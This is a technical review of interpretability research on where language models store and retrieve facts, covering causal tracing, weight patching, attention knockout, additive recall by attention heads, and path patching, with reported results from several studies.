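The trace adds almost nothing to predictions of how well an edit works in Fact Erasure, although one might expect this task to depend most on where the fact is stored, since it only has to remove the fact. Hase and colleagues tested it on the 489 facts whose correct answer started with a probability of at least 2%, so that there was something to erase.

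Fact Forcing is the editing task most similar to tracing. Both use the same noisy input and raise the probability of the same answer, but Fact Forcing changes weights, while tracing restores activations for a single run. The task has little practical use, because nobody needs a model to recognise a landmark from a noisy embedding. With fine-tuning, it produced the study's strongest relation between tracing and edit success. The trace alone explains about 10% of the variance in edit success, but most of that overlaps with the choice of layer, and the trace adds only about 3 percentage points beyond it. This addition is statistically significant but too small to help much in choosing a layer. In GPT-2 XL, the largest gain was about 2 points, again in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning.

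Hase and colleagues attribute the relation to the noisy input, because the other differences, the target answer and whether the edit raises or lowers a probability, seem to matter little. Their explanation makes sense if tracing measures how well particular layers can repair a noisy run. If restoring a layer's output brings back "Seattle", that layer may also be a good place to train a repair. Editing with an intact prompt is a different problem, because the model already has the right information and the edit has to outweigh it.

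### Why edits work away from the traced layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override the information from other layers. ROME is well suited to this because it optimizes its new value for the final prediction, which includes the effect of all the later layers. Holmov and colleagues measured an unusually large contribution at the edited layer, which fits this explanation.

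They summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they point out that it should matter where information enters the running sum, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers arbitrarily does great damage. They leave this question to later work. Another possibility is that GPT-J retrieves a fact in several steps, with no single layer responsible.

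Hase and colleagues say that where a forward pass carries a fact and where it is best to intervene are separate questions, so their results do not invalidate what tracing measures. They credit tracing with revealing the role of the early and middle MLP layers at the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, though they note that a test on individual facts would be stronger evidence than a comparison of averages.

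Averages over facts may still help in choosing a layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares the average trace with the average success of MEMIT edits at each position of a four-layer editing window. The rank correlation is 0.98 in the diffusion model LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, another diffusion model. A researcher can't know in advance whether the correlation will be high in their model, so they would still need to try edits at several layers, which is how this paper chose the layers it edited.

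### Patching weights instead of activations

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, intervene on weights instead of activations. They use pairs of models with the same architecture, a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. Keeping the input fixed, they copy the weights of one component, either an attention head or a single MLP neuron, from the trained model into the base model and measure how much of the trained model's behaviour appears. For a head, they copy only the query and output weights, because in many models several heads share the key and value weights.

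An instruction such as "write in capital letters" affects a whole reply, so the probability of one next token is a poor measure of success. Sun and colleagues instead define a direction v, the average difference between the trained model's hidden states with and without the instruction, at a chosen layer and position. If s(M) is the similarity between v and the hidden state of model M, the score for component c is

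E(c) = (s(base with c replaced) − s(base)) / (s(trained) − s(base))

averaged over prompts. It has the same form as the fraction restored in a trace, but the numerator comes from a change of weights.

They applied weight patching to three pairs of Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, on six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether a model followed the instructions. For comparison, they also used activation patching, which copied activations from the trained model into the base model. On the capital-letters task in the smallest model, activation patching mainly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out more MLP neurons in the lower layers.

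Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring the heads alone recovered little of it. Restoring the neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the lower neurons produce the signal and that the heads gather it and pass it on. If so, tracing back from the heads should lead to the same neurons. To check, they traced back from the 20 highest-ranked heads and compared the neurons that supply each head with those found by weight patching. Averaged over the six tasks, the overlap was 34% to 37% across all 20 heads, and 54% to 57% for the best-matching head.

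This suggests that a strong trace can mislead someone choosing which weights to edit, because the state with the largest effect may collect information that weights in earlier layers produced. Weight patching also avoids one weakness of ROME as evidence, because it copies trained weights instead of optimising them to pass the test.

The method needs a pair of models that differ in the relevant ability, and no version of GPT-J exists that lacks only the location of the Space Needle. Sun and colleagues studied instruction following, so their experiments don't show where a model stores facts from its original training. Even for instructions, a high score shows that a component's new weights help recreate the signal, but other components might do so too.

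Testing every neuron is also slow. In the 13-billion-parameter model it took about 20 days of computing, while a gradient approximation took 28 seconds. But the two methods agreed on only 49% of the top 1,000 neurons in that model, compared with 80% in the smallest one. Sun and colleagues therefore use the approximation to select candidates and then test the best of them exactly.

The scores have some practical value. When Sun and colleagues copied only the highest-ranked 5% of components into the base model, those chosen by weight patching recovered more instruction-following ability than those chosen by activation patching. They also used the scores to merge models fine-tuned for different purposes, giving each model more influence over the components that mattered most to it. The merged models had the best average benchmark score in three of four combinations. For a coding model and an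 instruction-following model, the average was 37.8, compared with 34.5 for the best earlier method. For coding and mathematics, an earlier method did slightly better, 33.7 against 33.2. The merging experiment included no version guided by activation patching, so it doesn't show whether patching weights caused the gains.

### Localization as a guide to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning raises the same problem as editing, since a researcher has to choose which weights to train. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, fine-tuned a small open model, Pythia-410M, on three sets of questions and then patched activations from the fine-tuned model into the original. Of 408 components, the best five recovered 93% of the gain in the answer's log-probability on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. They recovered 103% on biomedical questions and 34% on mathematics problems. (The figure can exceed 100% because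 the patched model can score better than the fine-tuned one.)

Asiaee then trained small adapters, which add a few trainable weights to selected layers and leave the rest of the model fixed. All the adapters had equal numbers of trainable weights. The table gives the average loss on test questions, where lower is better:

| Choice of layers | Mathematics | General knowledge | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
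| Patching scores | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| Random | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |

On mathematics, choosing layers by patching gave worse results than choosing them at random. On the other two sets it gave slightly better results, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. The comparison may underrate localization, because Asiaee chose layers by the scores of their attention heads, while at least three of the top five components in the full ranking were MLP blocks. The patching result is also narrow. On MMLU, 89% of the gain came from the token that marks the end of the answer, so the five components mostly carry information about when to stop.

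A theorem in the same paper explains how patching can succeed where training does not. If the loss can't change by more than L times the change in the model's outputs, some adapter satisfies

loss of adapter ≤ loss of fine-tuned model + L(δ + ε)

Here δ is the average distance between the outputs of the patched model and the fine-tuned model, and ε is the distance between the patched model and the closest imitation of it that the permitted weight changes can produce. Good localization makes δ small, but ε can still be large, because a patch inserts the right activations directly, while an adapter has to compute them.

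Training can also change which components matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, used activation patching to find a circuit of 800 weight matrices for a task in Mistral-7B, then trained only those matrices. On arithmetic, this gave better accuracy than training the whole model, but no clear advantage over training 800 random matrices with the same balance of attention and MLP matrices. The benefit seems to come from training fewer weights, whichever ones they are. When they trained the whole model, the circuit moved to other components, the attention part more than the MLP part.

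The researchers expected localization to work better for knowledge, which they associate with the more stable MLP layers. They tested this by training models to forget either the biology questions in WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, or a pattern-completion skill. For biology, targeting the localized components gave a forgetting score of 73.6%, compared with 71.6% for random components, and left accuracy on unrelated questions at 45.7%, compared with 44.1%. For the pattern-completion skill, the localized components had advantages of only 0.3 and 0.8 points on these two measures. Localization may therefore help slightly when the target is factual knowledge, but the difference is small and comes from one dataset.

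Chen and colleagues got much better results on arithmetic when they located the circuit in a fine-tuned model, then trained only those components in the original model. This supports their claim that the useful components change during training. The method isn't practical yet because it requires full fine-tuning first. They suggest that gradients might predict the fine-tuned model's circuit in advance.

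The type of component may also matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact, by adding the subject's attributes to the hidden state, from components that extract the answer and raise its logit. On CounterFact, causal tracing selects a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. The paper argues that this makes edits less robust, because they change how the model extracts the fact but leave much of the lookup intact. Editing without localization has the same bias, so tracing may fail to correct the bias rather than cause it. The paper identifies the lookup components through its own analysis of the model, so comparing weights can't confirm that those components are the right ones to edit.

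## Blocking attention to follow a fact from subject to answer

Causal tracing finds strong effects at the last subject token and at the end of the prompt, but it doesn't show that information travels from the subject to the end. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested whether it does by blocking attention. One of their prompts is "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". The subject is "Beats Music", and Geva and colleagues treat all the other words as expressing the relation. Information about Beats Music has to reach the last token, "by", through attention.

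### Attention knockout

An attention head working at position r gives each position c a score s(r, c), then converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

A(r, c) = exp(s(r, c) + M(r, c)) / Σ exp(s(r, j) + M(r, j)), summing over all positions j

The head collects information from each position in proportion to its weight. The mask M is 0 for the current and earlier positions and −∞ for later ones. Because the exponential of −∞ is zero, no token can read from a later one. Attention knockout uses the same mask to block a connection that the model normally has. To stop "by" from reading "Music", the researcher sets M at that pair of positions to −∞ in every head of the chosen layers. The state at "Music" doesn't change, and "is" and "owned" can still read it.

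If researchers block the connection at only one layer, the same information may reach "by" one layer earlier or later. Geva and colleagues therefore block it at several neighbouring layers at once, nine of the 48 in GPT-2 XL and five of the 28 in GPT-J, and move this window through the network. They measure the change in the answer's probability as a fraction of its original value, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 counts as a 60% drop.

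Causal tracing tests which states can restore the answer, while knockout starts from an intact run and tests at which layers one position needs to read another. The two methods can identify different layers without contradicting each other. For example, restoring the state at "Music" after layer 15 might bring back "Apple" even if "by" doesn't read that position until layer 30.

A knockout also changes what the head reads from the remaining positions, because their weights must still sum to one. *WISH* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, derives that each remaining weight is divided by 1 − B, where B is the total weight the blocked positions had. Suppose a head at "by" gives 0.8 of its weight to "Beats Music", 0.1 to "owned" and 0.05 each to "is" and "by". Blocking the subject raises the weight on "owned" to 0.5 and the other two weights to 0.25 each. The head loses the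 subject and takes in five times as much from every other position, and either change could affect the prediction.

### The relation arrives before the subject

Geva and colleagues ran the experiment on CounterFact prompts that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. In both models, blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers.

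Part of this effect has little to do with facts. GPT models rely heavily on the first position in the prompt, whichever word is there, and in "Beats Music is owned by" that position belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment but left the first position open, blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability by at most 40%. Leaving it open made a larger difference for the relation in some layers. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, blocking the relation lowered the probability by about 20% when the first position was also blocked, and by less than 5% when it was left open. The two separate peaks remained, so the order in which the information arrives doesn't depend on this bias. However, the 60% figure probably overstates how much the answer depends on information about the subject.

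To find out which part of the name matters, they blocked attention to all the subject tokens except one. The model usually kept its prediction when the last subject token was left open, but the answer typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability when only an earlier one was. This supports the copying step that Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022, since the prediction depends on the last prompt token attending directly to the last subject token.

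The experiment gives weaker evidence about connections whose removal does no harm. Geva and colleagues warn that information can leak between two positions in layers below the blocked window. Information can also move indirectly, from "Music" to "owned" and then from "owned" to "by". Blocking a wider window reduces the leakage between the two positions, but it locates the transfer less precisely and disrupts the model more. Blocking attention to the relation in a single layer had no clear effect in GPT-2 XL, which may mean that several layers carry the relation.

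### What the subject's state contains

Knockout shows that "by" needs information from "Music", but doesn't identify that information. To investigate it, Geva and colleagues projected middle-layer hidden states onto the vocabulary. They multiplied each state by the matrix that normally converts the final-layer state into token scores, then looked at the highest-scoring tokens. For "iPod Classic" in GPT-2 XL, these include "Edition", "Mini" and "version" at layer 25, and "iPod", "Bluetooth" and "Apple" at layer 35.

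To measure this over many subjects, they defined the attributes rate:

1. For each subject, they retrieved 100 paragraphs from Wikipedia with a standard search algorithm, BM25, and kept those with the exact name in the text or a title. This left about 58 paragraphs per subject for GPT-2 XL.
2. They split the paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and tokens shorter than three characters. About 1,150 candidate attributes remained.
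3. They projected the subject's state onto the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attributes rate is the share of these tokens that appear among the candidates.

At the last subject token, the rate rises through the network to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it is well above the rate at other positions. Choosing tokens at random from the vocabulary of about 50,000 would give roughly 2%, and the average of the subject's token embeddings gives 4.1% in GPT-2 XL. The layers after the embeddings must therefore add most of the related words.

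However, the score can count words that are related to the subject but aren't facts about it. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Any of them would count if a retrieved paragraph mentioned it. The score also misses correct words that the paragraphs don't use. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reduces this second problem by counting tokens similar in meaning to plausible answers.

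Geva and colleagues then tested which layers add the related words, a process they call subject enrichment. Using a procedure they call sublayer knockout, they set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive layers and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing the early MLP outputs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, which would take a rate of 50% down to 6%. Removing attention outputs in the same way lowered it by less than 30%.

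For Beats Music, they found a neuron in layer 20 whose output vector favours "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS". They chose such examples by hand and did not measure how common they are.

The 88% figure supports the 2022 view that MLP layers supply facts about the subject, but it has two weaknesses as evidence. Windows at the bottom of the network include the first MLP layer, which GPT-2 needs for almost any task. The experiment also measures a list of associated words rather than whether the model still answers "Apple".

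### Extracting one answer

The state at "Music" may contain dozens of associations, but only the owner correctly completes the prompt. To see where the answer emerges, Geva and colleagues projected the output of each attention and MLP layer at the last position onto the vocabulary. If the top token was the model's eventual answer, they counted an extraction event. The extraction rate is the share of prompts with such an event in at least one layer. In GPT-2 XL, it was 68.2% for attention layers and 31.3% for MLP layers. In GPT-J, it was 76.7% and 41%.

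They combined this measure with knockout in GPT-2 XL:

| Positions the last token can't read | Extraction rate for attention |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| The subject | 30.2% |
| All tokens outside the subject, including itself | 31.5% |
| Everything except the last subject token and itself | 44.4% |
| Everything except the first token | 0% |

When the last token can attend only to itself and the last subject token, it still gets the answer for 44.4% of prompts. Its state can already contain information about the relation by then, because that information arrives earlier.

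Attention doesn't seem to simply copy an answer that already stands out at the subject. On average, the correct token ranks about 1,000th in the projection of the subject's state but first in the attention output. Geva and colleagues also gave later attention layers outdated subject states, taken from a lower layer. This reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%, so extraction depends on the enrichment in between. Outdated states at the other positions reduced it less. At those positions, the first layer alone raised the extraction rate from 5% to 59%, which suggests that a word like "owned" is ready for use after very little processing.

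Some of the missing knowledge may be in the attention weights. Each head has a matrix, W_VO, that determines what it writes when it reads a given state. With E as the embedding matrix, Geva and colleagues calculated

G = Eᵀ W_VO E

which gives a score for every pair of tokens. A high score for "iPod" and "Apple" means that a head reading the embedding of "iPod" would promote "Apple". For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head with the correct answer among its ten highest-scoring tokens for some part of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL these pairs were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

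This complicates the hypothesis that the middle MLP layers store facts, because the link from a company to its owner could be partly in the attention weights of later layers. But some of the pairs look more like guesses based on names. One head links "van" to "Amsterdam", which gives the right answer for the theologian Philippus van Limborch but would give the same answer for many other Dutch names. Heads that extract answers for many prompts also contain pairs such as "Sven" and "Swedish" or "Hiro" and "Japanese". G only approximates what a head does, because it is calculated from raw embeddings, while the real heads read states that many earlier layers have changed.

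### The three-step account

From these experiments, Geva and colleagues proposed that the model recalls a fact in three steps. First, early MLP layers add many associations to the state at "Music". Second, information from "is owned by" reaches the last position. Third, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation as a query to extract "Apple" from the subject's state.

The evidence for the steps differs in kind:

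| Step | Evidence from interventions | What rests on projection |
|---|---|---|
| Subject enrichment | Removing early MLP outputs changes the subject's later state | That the state contains attributes of the subject |
| Relation transfer | Blocking the other tokens lowers the answer's probability | Nothing, but the experiment doesn't identify what they pass on |
| Attribute extraction | Blocking the subject lowers the answer's probability | That attention delivers the answer itself, and that some heads store it |

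Geva and colleagues acknowledge that projection is approximate, especially in early layers, where the states may be in a different format from those in the top layer. They doubt that this explains the rising attributes rate, since the rate keeps increasing in the last few layers, where projection works better. The problem still matters in the iPod example, because "Apple" is missing from the tokens listed at layer 25, but the state could already carry that information in a form the top layer's matrix can't reveal.

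None of these experiments directly tests whether the relation works as a query. Blocking attention to "owned" might hurt the prediction because the upper heads use the relation to select which fact about the subject to retrieve, or because "owned" makes company names more likely whatever the subject is.

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, provided more direct evidence for the query. They inserted the last token's state from an English prompt into a run on a prompt in another language. At some layers, the model then applied the English prompt's relation to the other prompt's subject. In the decoder-only models XGLM and EuroLLM, the inserted state carried only the relation at earlier layers and also carried the output language at later ones. Because the state works with a new subject, it can't simply contain the old answer. This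 supports the view that the last position holds an instruction that the model applies to the subject.

Probing gives similar evidence. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) used the attention heads' output just before the answer to train classifiers to recognise which of five relations a sentence expresses. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the classifiers were right 91% of the time. When they were given only the part of that output that came from the end of the first entity's name, accuracy fell to 65%. Most of the usable information about the relation therefore seems to come from other tokens, though probing can't establish that the model uses it.

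### Knockout in other models

The late transfer from the subject has been replicated more consistently than the early transfer from the relation. Fierro and colleagues found the late transfer in XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, which has a separate encoder and decoder. But in EuroLLM and mT5, the tokens outside the subject mattered at an early stage and again at a late one. In XGLM, they mattered most in the early layers but remained important to the end. So information from the relation doesn't always arrive before information from the subject.

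In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLP layers extracted the answer for most languages without attention first extracting it, although attention played the larger role in English. When Fierro and colleagues ran causal traces on XGLM, they found no early MLP site at the subject, even for English prompts.

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to Mamba, a family of models that carry information forward in a running state instead of using standard attention. Each token's influence on a later one still corresponds to an entry in a matrix, and setting that entry to zero blocks the connection. The main comparison used 672 facts that all the models knew. In both GPT-2 and Mamba, cutting the last token off from the subject did the most damage in the middle to upper layers. The transformers Llama 3 and Mistral showed the same late transfer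 from the subject. GPT-2 depended on the relation in early layers, while the Mamba models depended on it mainly in later layers.

When Endy and colleagues prevented the last token in Mamba-1 from using its own input in the last nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They have no explanation for this. It suggests that a knockout can do more than remove information, and can push a model into an unusual state that happens to favour the right answer.

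Information can also leak past the block in models that mix types of attention. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) studied Qwen3.5 models, which alternate between standard and linear attention. Linear attention summarises earlier tokens in a running state, so it could still carry information about the subject if only the standard layers were blocked. The paper also tested facts stated in the prompt. For these, the model reads the answer from the position where the prompt gives it, and the subject's position holds no copy of the answer. The three steps therefore describe recall from weights but don't cover every way a model can answer a factual question.

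### Recall as a sum of partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) revised the account of the third step by studying individual attention heads. In *Summing Up The Facts*, they examined 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8b. For each head, they calculated how much its output adds directly to the logit of the correct answer. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, they could also divide this contribution between the subject and the relation.

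For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads, which Chughtai and colleagues call subject heads, attend to the subject and promote "Italy", often along with "Rome". Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries without favouring Italy. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the last position also promote many countries. "Italy" is the only word that all of these components promote, so no single one has to identify the answer.

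A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose only three answers are possible, and the heads add these amounts to their logits:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads that read the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The sums give "Italy" a probability of 79%. Either set of heads alone would give it 47% and leave it tied with another answer, so blocking either the subject or the relation would lower its probability by about 40% in relative terms. Geva and colleagues measured similar drops, but no head in this example uses the relation to query the subject, so attention knockout alone can't distinguish the two mechanisms.

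The model's other predictions fit the additive account. For the Colosseum prompt, the most likely token is "Italy", followed by "Albania" and then "Rome". A precise query for the country would be unlikely to promote a city. Chughtai and colleagues also found that subject heads respond even when their information is irrelevant. For example, one promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

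Over the whole dataset, subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, leaving out several components that lower the logit. To check that each group matters, Chughtai and colleagues removed its direct contribution to the output. They left its effects on later layers in place, because later components can otherwise compensate for the removal. The balance between the mechanisms depended on the question. For prompts about countries, the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 0.51 to about 1.8 without the subject heads and to about 4.1 without the relation heads. For prompts about the main nutrient in a food, removing the relation heads raised the loss by only 11%, while removing the subject heads almost tripled it.

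To test for the query that Geva and colleagues had proposed, Chughtai and colleagues looked for subject heads that attend more to the subject when the relation calls for the kind of information those heads extract. They found only a few, all of which extract information about countries. Mixed heads leave more room for interaction between subject and relation, and the boundary between the types is partly arbitrary, because a head counts as a subject head if the subject supplies more than ten times as much of its contribution as the relation does.

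Larger models may combine the two sources earlier. In Pythia-6.9b, one head attends only to the relation in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but still promotes "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues suspected that an earlier head had copied information about Jordan to the word "sport". When they blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the later head promoted the same sports for every player. A knockout between the subject and the last token would miss this indirect route.

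Later work broadly keeps the three steps but places them at more token positions. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) notes that when the relation follows the subject, enrichment and extraction can also occur at the relation tokens and the last token.

### Two stored answers to one question

If recall adds up several signals, a model that has learned two incompatible facts should produce signals for both. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created such conflicts by training models on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of them, a second biography changed one detail. For example, Niels Cavalli went to the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. After this training, GPT-2 XL gave the two conflicting answers average probabilities of 43% and 41%. A copy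 trained without the contradictions gave the original answer 66%.

Pham and colleagues projected the states at each layer onto the vocabulary and found that uncertainty fell at the same pace in both copies until layer 40. It then kept falling in the copy without contradictions but rose in the other. They conclude that the conflict arises in the last few layers. But the projection shows only when two answers become visible as likely tokens, and both could be present in earlier layers in another form.

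They then tried to change the outcome by patching attention outputs from the conflict-free copy into the conflicted model at the last token. They also tested conflicts about real entities, which they created by training on altered passages. The table shows how often patching switched GPT-2 XL from the contradictory answer to the original one:

| What they patched | Invented people | Real entities |
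|---|---|---|
| The best single attention layer | 21% | 14% |
| 30 heads from any layers | 68% | 48% |
| Five heads important in at least half of the conflicts | 5% | 3% |

An attention layer in GPT-2 XL has 25 heads, so the second row involves only slightly more heads than the first. Its advantage may come from being able to choose heads from different layers. Pham and colleagues selected heads that directly raised the logit of the unwanted answer, so some success is unsurprising, but random sets of the same size did worse on real entities.

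The last row led them to doubt that models have a general mechanism for resolving conflicts. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and that the stronger signal determines the answer, much as in the additive account. The evidence is less clear in Qwen3-4B, where patching 24 shared heads switched 52% of the answers about invented people but only 14% of those about real entities. Those heads could be a shared mechanism for conflicts, or they could supply the names of universities and companies, the only details that differed between the invented biographies.

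Pham and colleagues produced all these conflicts by fine-tuning, and a model may handle contradictions from its original training differently. Because they intervened only on attention, their experiments also don't show whether the MLP layers at "Niels Cavalli" supply one university or both before attention reads the name.

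## Patching paths instead of single states

Attention knockout removes everything one position would have read from another, whichever component produced it. Patching a single attention head is also coarse, because the head's output joins the running sum, where every later layer can read it, and the measured effect includes the effects through all of those layers. Path patching replaces the signal only along chosen routes, so one reader receives the new signal while the others still receive the original. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first form of the method to study how GPT-2 small completes the John and Mary sentences. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to claims about any number of paths.

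### Tracing backwards from the answer

Across 100,000 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small gives the correct name (here "Mary") a logit that averages 3.56 higher than that of the wrong name ("John"). To find the attention heads responsible, Wang and colleagues choose one head as the sender and either the model's output or an input to a later head as the receiver.

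1. They run the original sentence and a version with three unrelated names, and save what every head produces in each run.
2. They run the original sentence again with the sender's output from the other version. All other heads between sender and receiver keep their original outputs, so the change can reach the receiver only through the running sum and the MLP layers. They record what the receiver gets.
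3. They run the original sentence once more, give the receiver this recorded input, let everything after it respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

When the receiver was the model's output, patching the three name movers (in layers 9 and 10) sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching the two heads that make the correct name less likely raised it.

The next step was to find which heads influence the name movers. An attention head has three kinds of input. The query at its own position and the keys at all the positions it can read together determine where it attends. The values determine what it copies from there. When only the paths into the name movers' queries were patched, four heads in layers 7 and 8 had notably large effects. Patching all four along these paths shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". Ordinary patching would also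 have shown that these four heads matter, but not that they act through the name movers' queries.

Wang and colleagues then traced the steering heads' values to four heads that act at the second "John". Two attend to the first "John" and two to the word after it. The finished circuit has 26 heads and no MLP layers, and paths through MLP layers count as direct. Removing any single MLP layer after the first had little effect on performance, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task, so the circuit of heads is only part of the mechanism.

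### A claim as a set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues express a localization claim as a list of important paths from the input to the output. To test it, they feed the original input to the important paths and a second input to all the others. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same. Causal tracing instead restores one state and looks for a change in the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues regard causal tracing as a special case of their method, with the original input plus noise as the second input.

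In an ordinary forward pass, each component sends the same output to every later component, so two later components can't receive different versions of it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this by copying every shared component, together with everything that feeds into it, until each path has its own copy of the input. The copies have the same weights, so the expanded network gives the same output as the original if every copy of the input has the same value.

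Their example is a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to a running sum. The first layer turns x into f0(x) + x. The second applies f1 to this sum and adds the result to it. Writing out the whole calculation and numbering each occurrence of x gives

G = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

Suppose f0 doubles its input and f1 triples it. With every input set to 1, the output is 3 × (2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting only x3 to 0 gives 3 × (0 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 6. The same can be done for each path:

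| Input set to 0 | Path | Output | Fall from 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | Through f0, then f1 | 6 | 6 |
| x2 | Through f1 only | 9 | 3 |
| x1 | Through f0 only | 10 | 2 |
| x0 | Past both layers | 11 | 1 |

Setting f0's output to 0 everywhere it is used would give 3 × (0 + 1) + 0 + 1 = 4, a fall of 8. Path patching separates this into a fall of 6 through f1 and a fall of 2 through the direct path to the output. It can also test claims that a list of components can't express, such as that f0 and f1 both matter but f1 doesn't use f0's output.

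The number of paths doubles with each layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 attention layers and 48 MLP layers, so it has 2⁹⁶ paths, even ignoring separate heads and token positions. Testing a claim about which paths matter doesn't require a separate run for each path, because all the paths assumed to be unimportant receive the same second input, and a program can compute their shared parts once.

Using the same second input for all these paths also avoids some unnatural states. Suppose three components compute the same function and a later component takes the mean of their outputs. If all three receive replacements from the same input, the mean is a value the model would normally produce for that input. If the replacements come from three different inputs, the mean may be a value that no single input would produce.

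### The average unexplained effect

Write x for the original input, x′ for the second input, and G_H(x, x′) for the output when the paths in claim H receive x and all others receive x′. The function δ measures the difference between two outputs, for example as a KL divergence or an absolute difference in loss. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define

average unexplained effect = mean of δ(G(x), G_H(x, x′)) over pairs of inputs

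average total effect = mean of δ(G(x), G(x′)) over the same pairs

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

In the two-layer example, with 1 as the original input and 0 as the second, the total effect is 12. The claim that every path matters except the one through both layers leaves 6 unexplained, so it explains 50% of the effect. The claim that every path matters except the one past both layers leaves 1 unexplained, so it explains 92%. The proportion is negative if the patched outputs are further from the original outputs than the second input's outputs are.

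When δ measures a difference in loss, a high proportion can mislead. Suppose a model answers a question with two options at a loss of 0.1, and the paths in the claim give a loss of 0.6. If the second input makes the model confidently wrong, with a loss of 5.1, the claim explains 90% of the total effect of 5. Yet a loss of 0.6 is barely better than random guessing, which gives 0.69. For such cases, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest dividing by the loss of a uniform guess instead of the total effect, which would lower the proportion explained to 28%.

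### Testing the standard account of induction

Given only the token "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" or "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it is much more confident in "athan". This behaviour, continuing a repeated sequence the way it continued before, is called induction. Elhage and colleagues had explained it with two attention heads in different layers:

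- At "athan", a previous-token head attends to the "N" just before it and adds the information that the preceding token was "N".
- At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position that carries this information, which is "athan", and raises the probability of "athan" as the next token.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested how much of the behaviour this account covers in a small model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. They used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 (layer 0, head 0) as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. The inputs were the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts that the model had not seen in training, and δ was the absolute difference in the loss on the actual next token. Replacing everything that passes through the two induction heads changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token.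 The percentages below are shares of this effect, not of the whole model's performance.

| Version of the claim | What it allows | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The minimal account | 28.2% |
| Positional | A token can also reach the induction heads through first-layer heads at its own position | 48.6% |
| Long | The heads can match a sequence of up to three tokens | 55.2% |
| Final | Head 1.5 can also attend to a token because of what that token is | 73.5% |

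In the initial claim, the induction heads' values come directly from "athan", their queries come directly from the second "N", and their keys depend only on the previous-token head. Tested separately, the claims about values, queries and keys explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% of what the induction heads do. Tested together, they explained 28.2%, so this minimal account leaves out most of the heads' behavior even in this small model.

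The first refinement took into account that several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. These heads add a transformed copy of the token at that position to the running sum, and the induction heads could have learned to read both this copy and the original. Allowing these extra paths raised the proportion explained to 86.2% for the values and 72.6% for the queries, but only to 55.8% for the keys. The new version of the keys also left out everything before the first "N", to keep the claim small.

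The small gain for the keys suggested that some of those earlier tokens matter. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, so the model may match repeated sequences, not just repeated tokens. After "Mary Ann Smith", for example, a second "Mary Ann" would be a better match than "Ann" alone. A window of three tokens raised the proportion for the queries and keys together from 52.5% to 59.5%.

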